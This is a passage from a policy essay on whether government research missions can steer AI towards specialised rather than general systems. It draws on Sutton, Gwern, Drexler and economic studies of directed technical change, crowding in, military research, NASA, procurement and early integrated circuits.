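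His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later.

However, Sutton's bitter lesson is an incomplete argument against specialised systems, because it favours general methods over hand-built knowledge, and a mission can use general methods for a bounded goal. The winning chess program he cites could only play chess. A laboratory that wanted a better model of a reactor core could follow his advice completely by training a network on millions of simulations instead of writing rules by hand. GraphCast did roughly this for the weather.

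The argument from general methods to general systems also requires that what a model learns from one task helps it with others. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which a specialised system costs $1 trillion per task to train from scratch, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. Both approaches cost $1 trillion for one task, but for two tasks the specialised systems cost $2 trillion and the general model costs $1.001 trillion.

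Let F be the cost of a general model, A the cost of adapting it to one task, and S the cost of building a specialised system for one task. For n tasks, the general route is cheaper when F + nA < nS, which means n > F/(S − A). Suppose a reactor tool costs $20 million to build from scratch, adapting a general model costs $5 million, and the general model itself costs $1.5 billion. The general route is then cheaper only above 100 tasks, so a government with one goal should build the specialised tool.

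But frontier developers have already spent the $1,500 million. A government that can rent their model compares $5 million plus fees with $20 million for a specialised system, and will often prefer the general model even for its first task. This is a problem for a mission meant to steer AI away from generality, because the cheapest way to reach a bounded goal may be to use a general system even where a specialised one would work equally well, and the fees help the developer pay for the next general model.

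Specialised systems are still cheaper to run. The same essay predicts that developers will shrink a general model once they have adapted it to a task, because a large model is expensive to run and much of its knowledge is unnecessary for a task such as translation. The saving matters much more for work that someone repeats millions of times than for a licence application that an engineer prepares twice a decade.

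### The pull towards agency

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a different case against bounded AI. He divides systems into tools, which only answer questions, and agents, which act, and argues that agents will displace tools because they are worth more to their users and will be more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law. If a person who checks each decision takes up a fraction h of the total time, even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The rule also applies to the Genesis Mission's Prometheus project, which aims to make reactor design and licensing ten times faster. If human review now takes 20% of the time and stays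 as it is, the limit is fivefold. A tenfold speedup would require the steps people still do at the old pace to take no more than 10% of the present total time, so the target creates pressure to remove engineers from the process, even if no one intended that.

People may also stop being useful for checking a system's work. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a human player teams up with a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, more of the losses came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

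The other half of the argument is about intelligence. An agent can learn faster by choosing which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and simply answer. He notes that this requires the agent to have enough data to find out when acting does not help.

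The ability to act gives an AI agent little advantage in the fields where specialised systems lead. AlphaFold and GraphCast learned from fixed archives and took no actions. A weather model cannot run experiments on the atmosphere, and every state it needs is already in the record. Agency should help much more where data are scarce and someone must decide which to collect, as in the search for a new alloy.

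Gwern's argument is also about autonomy rather than generality, since his trading program needs no knowledge outside its market. If he is right, his argument is a serious objection to Bengio's Scientist AI, which is meant to have no agency, and to Aguirre's insistence that people make the important decisions. It is a weaker objection to a mission whose only goal is a cheaper reactor, since a narrow agent would still be a specialised system.

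### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered the most developed reply to the idea that powerful AI must be one general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems, each performing a limited task. One service might translate, another might design a circuit, and others would develop new services as needed.

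Drexler starts from how people organise difficult work. No employee of a chemical company masters organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and the company would gain little if one did, because these fields hardly depend on one another. People learn them in parallel and a manager coordinates the results. Drexler expects machines to work the same way. He cites a translation system in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small networks, and the networks came to specialise although nobody had assigned them specialties.

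To explain how such a collection could handle any request even if no single service is broad, he imagines all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, and broader services cover larger regions. A new request goes to the nearest suitable service. If there is none, a service that trains other services creates one, at a higher cost and after a delay.

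If Drexler is right, developers could use bounded parts to do anything a general agent can do. This supports the first premise only up to a point, because Drexler also says that a complete and well-integrated set of services would constitute general artificial intelligence, only without a single agent at its centre. Aguirre accepts something similar in his own plan, which allows composite systems to be highly general and capable as long as no component comes close to AGI and people stay in control. If the design works, both approaches would make AI safer without making it less general. A mission that funded one reactor service would stay bounded, but 26 missions whose services shared a platform would together start to cover the full range of tasks.

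Drexler also misjudged how developers would build the services. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report four years later, he writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, large language models are one general technology that can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He notes that companies still specialise these models for particular jobs with further training and instructions, and he concludes that generality makes specialisation easier. He also concedes that the models weaken one of his arguments against single general systems, that they would be too complex to build.

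*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent essay, compares AI to an organisation that builds spacecraft. Planners produce competing proposals, managers take advice and choose among them, and separate units carry out tasks with fixed budgets. The essay argues that AI is already moving this way, since many leading products combine several models and ordinary programs. That seems a fair description of current practice, but the planner in such a product is usually a frontier developer's general-purpose model.

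### A general agent with specialised tools

Much recent work therefore combines the two kinds of system. A user gives a general-purpose model a goal in ordinary language. The model breaks the goal into steps, picks a specialised tool for a step and prepares its input. The tool does the calculation, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. *Calpha* describes a small version of this, in which the general model either replies in text or produces a special signal that starts the protein-folding component. In a reactor project, the model might run a program that simulates the flow of coolant, find that one pipe gets too hot, change the design and run the simulation again.

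The mixed design is often the sensible engineering choice, because the specialised tool supplies accuracy and the general model handles everything that has no fixed form. But it may not redirect effort away from general systems. Suppose a reactor mission spends $20 million a year, with $14 million going to the simulator and $6 million to a frontier developer for the use of its model. The $14 million redirects effort only if it draws away engineers the developer cannot replace. The $6 million is new revenue for general systems either way, and the developer may also learn from watching its model handle a long engineering project.

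A mission's data can have a similar effect. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned known protein structures into quiz questions, such as whether two amino acids touch. They trained a small general-purpose model on questions about 1,000 proteins and then gave it ten tests, none about protein structure. Its average score rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. When the answers came from random shapes instead of real proteins, the gain was only 0.9 points.

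The result calls for caution because one of the models tested gained nothing, and one task out of twelve accounted for three quarters of the improvement on the team's own test of spatial reasoning. The protein training in *Calpha*, by many of the same researchers, had lowered general ability. The small model also remained very poor at predicting how proteins fold. It scored about 0.17, which is typical of two unrelated proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Even so, the experiment suggests that an archive built for a bounded purpose can improve general systems that remain bad at that purpose. A mission that publishes a large scientific dataset could speed up open-ended AI without paying any frontier developer.

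### A rule for sorting goals

An official who wants a mission to favour specialised systems could ask three questions about each task:

1. Is there a large archive of past cases in a consistent format, or a simulator that can generate them?
2. Can a computer score an answer, and would a better score bring the public goal closer?
3. Does every case have the same kind of input and the same kind of output?

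If all three answers are yes, a specialised system will probably do the job best, or at least most cheaply. If the form of the work keeps changing, a general-purpose model is likely to take the lead, perhaps with specialised tools. The third question is included because of mathematics, where going by scores alone would have given the wrong winner. The table's judgements on reactors are estimates, because nobody has yet published a direct comparison for those tasks.

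| Task | Archive or simulator | Useful automatic score | Fixed form | Likely leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specialised |
| Ten-day weather forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specialised |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | Yes | Yes, once outcomes are known | Yes | Specialised |
| Proving open conjectures | Few formal proofs | Yes | No | General, with a specialised checker |
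| Simulating a reactor core | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specialised |
| Preparing a reactor licence | Few comparable cases | No | No | General |

The two reactor rows belong to the same mission, cheaper nuclear power, which needs both simulations and paperwork. Officials should therefore apply the rule to tasks rather than whole missions, and find out which task delays the goal most. If licensing causes most of the delay, an excellent simulator would satisfy the rule but barely speed up a reactor's opening.

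A high score on a bounded task can overstate progress toward a mission's goal. AlphaFold predicted protein shapes very accurately, but drug designers also needed to know how strongly a drug binds to its target, and they still need clinical trials after that. A system may also do well on average but fail on cases unlike any in the archived data, as AlphaFold 3 and the weather models have done, and those may be the cases the mission was set up to address.

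The rule is also based on a handful of fields, which is partly why it fits them. RumiFold suggests that the third question may be unreliable, since folding has as fixed a form as any task and a chat model has now learned to do it reasonably well. If general models come to match the best dedicated programs at a similar running cost, the rule will no longer hold for the field that best supports it.

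IFP hopes that the Genesis Mission will show other agencies how to judge whether a new model suits a task better than a frontier language model does. Officials could test the specialised and general systems on the same unseen cases before each award and at each milestone, and record the cost per answer. If the general model wins, a government could still choose the specialised system to keep money and data away from open-ended AI. It would then be paying extra to steer AI development, and would need to justify that cost separately from the promise of a cheaper reactor.

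## Whether research funding changes what private firms work on

A government that pays extra for specialised systems steers AI only if private firms change what they work on in response, which is the second premise of the argument for redirection. Economists have tested this premise in other industries, mostly with data on patents and research budgets. They have good evidence that public money increases research in the field it funds, but they know much less about whether it reduces research in other fields.

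### Why researchers follow an early lead

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, used the theory of directed technical change, which also underlies Acemoglu's proposals for pro-worker AI, to study energy. In their model, researchers can improve either clean or dirty technology, and each year they pick whichever pays better. The mathematics works for any two technologies, so the letters s and g below stand for specialised and general AI instead of clean and dirty energy. The expected profit from research on s, divided by the expected profit from research on g, is:

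(ηs/ηg) × (ps/pg)^(1/(1−α)) × (Ls/Lg) × (As/Ag)

If the result is above 1, researchers prefer specialised systems. The first term, η, is the chance that a research project succeeds. The others work as follows:

- **Price (p):** the backward technology produces less, so its output is scarcer and sells for more. This term favours the technology that is behind. The exponent depends on α, the share of machines in production.
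- **Market size (L):** an inventor can sell more machines in the sector that employs more workers.
- **Productivity (A):** each success improves on the best existing version, and a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one. This term favours the technology that is ahead.

The balance among the terms depends on how readily customers replace one product with the other. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which relative demand shifts when the relative price changes by 1%. The products are substitutes if ε is above 1, like electric and petrol cars, and complements that customers need together if it is below 1, like printers and ink. Once prices and employment have adjusted, the ratio is about (ηs/ηg) × (As/Ag)^((1−α)(ε−1)), ignoring a small correction for progress during the current year.

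Suppose, for example, that specialised systems are half as good as general ones, research is equally likely to succeed in both, and α is one third.

| Term | Substitutes (ε = 2.5) | Complements (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Market size | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Productivity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Profit from specialised relative to general research | 0.50 | 1.26 |

If general and specialised systems are substitutes, the head start and larger market of general systems outweigh the higher price of specialised ones, and a researcher earns half as much from specialised work as from general work. All researchers therefore work on general systems. This widens the gap, so specialised work pays even less the following year. Research keeps going to the technology with the early lead, whether or not it is the better one for society.

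A subsidy can reverse this. In the example, the government would have to more than double the profit from specialised research. All the researchers would then switch, and general systems would stop improving. If specialised systems got 10% better each year, they would catch up in eight years. The government could then end the subsidy, and the researchers would stay in specialised research. Waiting makes the subsidy more expensive. If the government started three years later, the general systems would be 2.7 times as good as the specialised ones, and the subsidy would have to last eleven years.

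Moving researchers to a different technology may not be enough to stop the old one from growing. Acemoglu and his co-authors found that if clean and dirty energy are only weak substitutes (ε between 1 and 1.5 when α is one third), a temporary subsidy shifts all research to clean technology, but dirty production keeps growing. This happens partly because better clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, which makes dirty machines easier to build. The equivalent in AI would be researchers moving to specialised systems while companies sold more use of general ones every year.

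Some of the model's assumptions suit energy better than AI. It assumes that patents last for one period, so nobody does research today for profits a decade away. Frontier AI developers do, and one that expected a subsidy to end might keep its general AI team together until then. In the basic model, advances in one technology also don't help the other, but developers often build specialised AI systems by adapting general ones, so stopping work on general systems would slow the specialised ones too.

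The most important assumption here is that the number of researchers is fixed, so every researcher who joins the clean side must leave the dirty side. The model therefore shows how a subsidy could redirect research, but it cannot show that a subsidy would do so rather than increase the total amount of research, because the assumption rules out an increase.

### When general AI is an input to the bounded work

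In the table's second column, general AI is an input to bounded work rather than a competitor to it. A general agent that plans a reactor project needs a simulator of the reactor core, and the simulator is more useful with an agent to run it. If the simulator lags behind, it holds up the whole project, so improving it yields a 26% higher return than improving the agent. Firms would improve the simulator without a subsidy until it caught up, and then they would improve both.

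According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a temporary subsidy for the simulator would help it catch up faster but would not change how researchers divide their time in the long run. If both technologies had equal chances of success, half the researchers would end up working on each. Public money for the reactor tool could therefore achieve its goal without reducing the effort that goes into general AI. For energy, the economists concluded from this version of the model that only an end to economic growth would prevent an environmental disaster.

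Specialised AI systems are probably substitutes for general models in some uses and complements in others. A general model that could read mammograms as well as a specialised system would be a substitute for it, and hospitals would buy one or the other. In drug discovery, a general agent might use a specialised program to predict a protein's shape, which makes them complements. A mission has a better chance of redirecting research when the two are substitutes, but for a complicated goal such as a cheaper reactor, they are probably complements.

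### What changed the direction of car makers

Cars offer a good test of the substitutes case, because the petrol engine had a lead of many decades over its rivals. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) followed the patents of 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted only inventions patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States, to screen out those of little value. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for the internal combustion engine as dirty.

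Aghion and his co-authors used fuel prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because taxes do, and each firm depends on some countries more than others. The study measured this dependence by where a firm had taken out patents before 1986. Leaving aside an adjustment for the size of each economy, a change in American prices would affect a firm with 20 American patents and 10 German ones twice as much as the same change in German prices.

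A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents the following year and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms were taking out nearly three times as many dirty patents as clean ones, so this meant roughly 8 more clean patents and 13 fewer dirty ones a year for every thousand firms. When the economists used fuel taxes alone instead of the full price, the changes shrank to about 4% for clean patents and 2% for dirty ones.

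Higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, as one would expect if car makers were responding to the cost of driving, although this estimate is less precise than the one for fuel prices. The result counts against the possibility that growing concern about the climate caused both the high fuel prices and the clean patents. Such concern would presumably have raised electricity prices too, so higher electricity prices would have gone with more clean patents.

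In the study, firms' past research also shaped their later research. A firm with a 10% larger stock of clean patents later produced about 3% more clean patents, and a firm with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents later produced 5% to 6% more dirty ones. Firms were also more likely to do clean research if their inventors worked in countries where other firms did a lot of it. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise by 40% and stay there for the world's stock of clean patents to overtake the dirty stock within 15 years. With a 10% rise, it took more than 25 years.

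Research subsidies did much less than prices to increase clean patenting. Aghion and his co-authors measured public research spending on energy-efficient transport and found no significant effect on clean patents. They could rule out a change of more than about half a percent for a 10% increase in spending. The same increase was associated with 0.8% more patents for fuel-efficient petrol engines, probably because most of the money was meant for energy efficiency. A larger programme aimed at electric cars might have done better. A mission that paid frontier developers to adapt their models to reactor work could easily have a similar result, improving the established technology without measurably advancing a replacement.

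Acemoglu and his co-authors would use a carbon tax mainly to cut present emissions and research subsidies to steer inventors, since a tax high enough to do both would harm the economy more than necessary. Among car makers, however, the price rather than subsidies steered inventors. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a cost on general systems, such as Aguirre's strict liability, and missions impose no such cost.

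### Private research in the funded field

Public funding looks more effective in studies of whole industries. These studies have to account for the fact that governments do not hand out research money at random. A ministry may fund a thriving industry where private research would have grown anyway, or a declining one where the funding would look useless even if it helped.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoided this problem by studying military research, whose funding depends more on wars and changes of government than on the prospects of any industry. As an earlier and longer version explains (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), they took each country's total defence research budget and estimated each industry's share from how the United States and France had divided theirs. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the American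 budget rose, and aerospace stood to gain far more than textiles. They could then check whether private research also rose more in industries such as aerospace. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and French firms from 1980 to 2015.

On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry, an effect known as crowding in. The preferred estimate is 5.2%, but the margin of error runs from about 1% to 9%. Among individual French firms, the increase was only 1.2%, with a margin of error that just includes zero. This figure may be lower because some of the benefit goes to other firms in the industry.

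Percentages like these are easy to misread, because the extra private money per public dollar also depends on how much each side was spending to begin with:

extra private spending per public dollar = elasticity × (private research ÷ public research)

Private research rises by about 0.52% for each 1% rise in public research, an elasticity of 0.52. In 2002, American aerospace firms spent $5.3 billion of their own money on research and received $4.3 billion from the government, so an extra public dollar would have brought about 64 cents of private research. For the French firms, an extra public euro brought 85 cents. At the average spending levels across all the countries and industries, the 0.52 elasticity gives $6 of private research per public dollar, but that figure reflects industries where public money is scarce. In AI, where private spending far exceeds public funding, the formula would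 give a still larger and less believable number.

Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons why public money might attract private money. A firm can reuse a laboratory it built for a government contract, or the skills its scientists learned during that work, in its own projects. A grant can help a firm that cannot borrow for risky research. Knowledge can also spread to other firms in the industry. A small maker of reactor components might benefit in all these ways, but a frontier AI developer that already raises billions from investors hardly needs a grant to make up for a lack of credit.

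Firms might also do more research because they expect the military to buy the results, which would be an effect of purchasing, not research funding. Moretti and his co-authors tested this and found that military spending on pay and equipment, excluding research, did not predict private research.

The economists also compared grants with tax credits, which reward research of any kind. In what they call a rough calculation, they estimated that if the United States abolished its federal research credit and spent the $11.3 billion it costs on grants, the grants would raise total research by about $31 billion, compared with $14 billion for the credit. If that is roughly right, a government can choose which fields to support without reducing the total amount of research.

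### Radar and the Moon

These estimates come from ordinary year-to-year changes in budgets. Supporters of missions have larger efforts in mind, the biggest being American research during the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid firms and universities to work on radar, penicillin, rockets and much else. According to *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), it signed 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion at recent prices. The federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture before the war, but at the height of the war it paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

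Gross and Sampat first compared technologies within American counties, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted the main radar laboratory. Before the war, patenting in the places and fields that OSRD later funded heavily had grown at the same pace as elsewhere. By 1970, those places and fields were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those without OSRD patents. The difference arose because new firms had started up or moved in and inventors benefited from having others nearby, not because government funding continued.

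The two economists then compared the United States with Britain and France. By 1970, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting in the quarter of technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily. Britain and France suffered far more war damage, which could have held back their inventors in every field, but that would not explain why the gap was larger in the heavily funded technologies than in the others.

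Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD's leaders did not just pick fields that were about to take off anyway, because the agency's rules required projects to help win the current war. The agency put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it expected rockets to matter mainly in future wars. Many of its technologies had barely existed before 1940. Funded fields had also grown at a similar rate to other fields before the war, which suggests that they were not already pulling ahead.

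This is the best evidence that a set of missions can change the direction of a country's research for decades. Research shifted towards electronics and communications, and OSRD's work also included early computing. The engineers had bounded goals, such as detecting aircraft or aiming shells, but the skills and components they produced contributed to some of the most general technologies.

The space race had more modest effects. NASA's budget, in 2021 prices, grew from $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, and at the peak more than 400,000 people worked on its projects. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) studied how this affected manufacturing in large urban counties between 1947 and 1992. Because NASA may have chosen places with good prospects, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American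 patents from before 1958 for counties and industries that already had them.

Output, employment and investment all rose more in those places once the space race began. Each dollar NASA paid its contractors raised local manufacturing output by about $1.60, close to other economists' estimates for ordinary government spending. Kantor and Whalley detected no productivity gains among neighbouring firms, though they note that they may have missed benefits outside manufacturing, in other countries, or from NASA's own laboratories and its work with universities.

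OSRD often paid for technologies that no company was developing, and the government had funded little research before then. NASA was in a hurry and gave contracts to firms that already had the necessary building blocks. An AI mission would probably be more like NASA, since the firms best able to carry it out are already doing related work with a great deal of private money. But the studies also measured different things, and patents can rise while productivity barely changes.

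### The missions that people study

Radar and the Moon landing are famous because they worked, so judging missions by them risks selection bias, a distortion that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the rest. The comparisons with other fields and places reduce the bias that comes from the government picking particular industries, but they cannot correct for the choice of which missions to study.

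Batbaatar et al. (2024) reviewed studies of 49 missions from around the world, two thirds of them in Europe. They classed 29 missions (59%) as still under way, 16 (33%) as successes and 4 (8%) as failures. That is an 80% success rate among finished missions, but the final rate for all 49 could be anywhere from 33% to 92%, depending on how many of the unfinished ones succeed.

Even the 16 successes are uncertain. Batbaatar and his co-authors relied on how each study described its mission, and many of those studies relied on interviews with participants, who have reasons to remember a project favourably. Academics may also be less likely to write about a programme that quietly closed. Most of the projects also did not meet the OECD's definition of a mission. The reviewers found that technological and agricultural missions seemed to succeed more often than those with broad social or ecological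 aims, which is mildly encouraging for a goal such as a cheaper reactor.

None of the 49 cases included a cost-benefit analysis or considered opportunity cost, meaning what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved. This leaves open whether the results were worth the resources, and the gap is more serious for a mission to redirect AI, because part of its purpose is to keep some general systems from being built.

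### Where the researchers come from

A funded mission still has to attract researchers. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. Scientists mainly applied when the topic was close to their existing work, and it took a great deal of money to get one to change topics even slightly. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may make up for the extra cost. His subjects were mostly academics, who may care more about their topic than a company's engineers do.

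If AI engineers behave the same way, a reactor mission would first attract people who already simulate physical systems, and few of them would come from teams that train general models. The mission could fill every post and have little effect on frontier developers.

Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that when the US government spent more on research, part of the money raised scientists' pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training more scientists takes years. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Firms without government contracts also had to pay the higher salaries, so some of them would have done less research.

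Economists usually treat this as a failure of policy, but redirection depends on it. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay brings a% more engineers into a field and leads other employers to cut their engineering staff by b%. When a mission hires engineers, the share that it takes from other employers is b/(a + b). In a field of 10,000 engineers, let a mission hire 200, and let b equal 1:

| Supply of engineers | New to the field | Taken from other employers | Rise in pay |
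|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible (a = 3) | 150 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Nearly fixed (a = 0.25) | 40 | 160 | 1.6% |

When the supply of researchers is nearly fixed, a mission mostly redirects existing research and raises salaries for every employer in the field. The more flexible the supply, the more the mission adds new research instead, and the less it raises salaries. A government therefore cannot fully combine low salary costs with drawing research away from other work.

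The evidence on pay is mixed. Across many countries, Moretti and colleagues found that public funding went with a large rise in the number of research staff and a much smaller rise in their pay. This points to a flexible supply of researchers and conflicts with Goolsbee's result. But the finding is only a correlation, and their defence-budget method gave estimates too imprecise to use. They suggest that the staff may have moved from other industries or other countries. If they came from other industries, research there may have fallen, which the study did not measure. The supply of engineers across the economy can also be flexible while the supply of people who can train the most capable AI models is nearly fixed.

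The wartime programme must have displaced a great deal of other work. By the autumn of 1941, OSRD projects already involved 78% of America's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. Yet Gross and Sampat cannot separate growth in the funded places from losses elsewhere, because an inventor who moved to a funded county would raise the figure there and lower it in the county they left. A gap of 50% could mean that the funded fields grew by 50% while the others stood still, or that they grew by 20% while the others shrank by 20%. Kantor and Whalley traced individual inventors and found that many moved towards the places where space work was done. But these inventors already worked in space industries, so they may not have changed fields.

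A study can detect redirection only if it counts research in the rival field as well as the funded one. Of the studies here, only the one on car makers comes close, because Aghion and colleagues counted patents for the technology that governments hoped to replace. They found that those patents fell when fuel became more expensive. When governments spent 10% more on research into efficient transport, the number of those patents changed by no more than about half a percent, and they could not tell whether it had gone up or down.

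## Government as a customer

Fuel prices steered invention by car makers more than public research money did. A government can raise a product's earnings more directly by buying it. A research grant pays only for the research, while the prospect of a large order gives a firm a reason to invest its own money first.

American agencies use grants to support research in the public interest, but they may sign a research contract only when they mainly want to acquire something for their own use. In *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) point out that a firm that does such research well often gets the production contract too, without further competition, which they call "guaranteed demand". The contractors in their data received an average of $93 million a year in production contracts, compared with $18 million in research contracts. After NASA chose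 only SpaceX to develop a lunar lander in 2021, Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs to stay in the contest.

A firm gains from spending its own money on research if it spends less than Δq × V, where V is the profit on the production contract and Δq is the resulting increase in its chance of winning that contract. Suppose an order for reactor software would bring $40 million in profit. If good research raises a firm's chance from 20% to 50%, it should be willing to spend up to $12 million. If the government plans to hold a fresh competition for the order, and the research raises the chance only to 30%, the limit falls to $4 million.

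Belenzon and Cioaca tested the idea on 4,520 listed American firms, using data up to 2015. An extra $10 million in research contracts led firms to spend $4.7 million more of their own money on research. The firms also published about 3% more scientific papers and employed 10% more renowned scientists, but they did not take out more patents. In 1988, the economist Frank Lichtenberg had estimated a similar effect, with an extra dollar of competitive government buying raising contractors' own research spending by 54 cents.

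The explanation is less certain than the effect. No contract states the promise of a later order, so Belenzon and Cioaca inferred it from where the effect appeared. In their study of defence budgets, Moretti and colleagues found that military spending on pay and equipment did not predict private research. The two findings are compatible if firms respond to orders that depend on research they have yet to do, but not to orders for things they already make.

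The effect has also weakened. Since the 1980s the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts, and a 1994 law shifted its purchasing from products made to its own specifications towards commercial ones. Reversing these changes would probably benefit large companies most. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) linked the private returns from government research to later production contracts only where the award was noncompetitive and the firm was large or did its own production. A frontier developer fits that description better than a small maker of specialised systems.

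### Open and specified competitions

A mission needs a specified goal, and the best evidence on what happens when government buyers specify what they want is discouraging. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, studied the US Air Force's research programme for small businesses. The Air Force had long invited proposals on narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds of competition used the same review process, but the open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine.

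Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the cutoff score for winning. Firms just above the cutoff should closely resemble firms just below it, so a jump in later success at the cutoff measures the effect of winning. Howell and her co-authors applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme, and followed them until early 2023.

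Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 17% across all applicants. It raised the chance of a patent by 8.9 points and of an unusually original patent by 7. The chance of attracting venture capital rose by about 12 points, although Howell and colleagues also give this figure as the gap between open and specified awards. Winning a specified award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Officials dislike that result because they want the programme to lead firms to larger contracts, not to be their continuing source of income.

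At $50,000 an award, an effect of 11.4 percentage points means the Air Force spent roughly $440,000 on open awards for each additional firm that went on to win a military contract. The margin of error is wide, so the true cost could be much higher or lower.

Applicants to the open competitions were smaller on average than applicants to the specified ones and more often based near San Francisco, Boston or New York, and firms like these might have done well under any rules. Howell and her co-authors found that adjusting for a firm's age, size and technology barely changed the results, and that young or small firms did not account for them. Among 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before trying an open one, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. In this group, the effect on venture capital was no longer distinguishable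 from zero after adjustments.

These were very small contracts, and a military purchase of a reactor or a fleet of aircraft may work differently. The study also matches awards to later contracts by firm, so a later contract could be for a different technology. But the specified awards failed by the Air Force's own standard, since the military needs a further contract to put anything from the programme into service.

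Howell and colleagues think the Air Force's open competitions worked partly because firms could adapt technology they were already developing for private customers to military use. The awards' effect on later contracts was larger among firms outside aerospace and defence. The Air Force got useful technology by following the direction firms had already chosen. If an agency held an open competition for AI, many applicants would presumably offer new uses for general-purpose models, and the agency would not have changed the direction of research.

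### Fixing the problem and leaving the method open

Supporters of missions can reply with Mazzucato's principle of specifying the problem and leaving the method open. The Air Force's main comparison did not test that approach, because it compared topics that often specified the product with open topics that specified no problem.

But some of the specified topics were looser than others. Howell and her co-authors used software to compare the proposals for each topic, and counted a topic as looser if the ideas in them varied more. Winning an award in a looser topic did more to increase a firm's patenting, and the originality and later citations of its patents, than winning in a narrower one. The evidence that it also did more to increase later military contracts was weaker, and there was no clear difference in venture capital. In the narrowest topics, winning seems to have reduced patenting.

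The Department of Energy already writes broader topics for its own small-business programme, including a recent one on geothermal energy in general. An earlier study by Howell found strong positive effects from that department's awards, and she and her co-authors suggest that the broad topics are one reason. This gives the reply some support. Still, a topic can attract varied proposals because it states a clear problem with many solutions or because it is vague, and the software could not distinguish the two cases.

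For AI, though, leaving the method open works against steering developers away from general-purpose systems. If the department promised a large order for any software that halved a reactor's operating costs, a frontier developer could win with a general-purpose agent. Excluding such agents would mean specifying the method again, which is closer to the kind of competition that did worst in the Air Force.

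### The first market for integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on one chip. In the early 1960s, one circuit could cost over $100, and civilian manufacturers had little use for them. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) credits two purchasing decisions with bringing integrated circuits into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force chose them soon afterwards for the Minuteman II missile.

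The economist John Tilton estimated how much of the industry's output the government bought:

| Year | Sales to government ($ million) | Sales to private buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government purchases of integrated circuits grew almost thirtyfold in six years, but the government's share of the market fell because private sales grew from nothing to nearly $200 million. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that some circuits for industrial customers by then cost only a dollar. The early government orders had let manufacturers practise at the government's expense. The government also often insisted on a second supplier for each part, which spread the know-how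 among firms.

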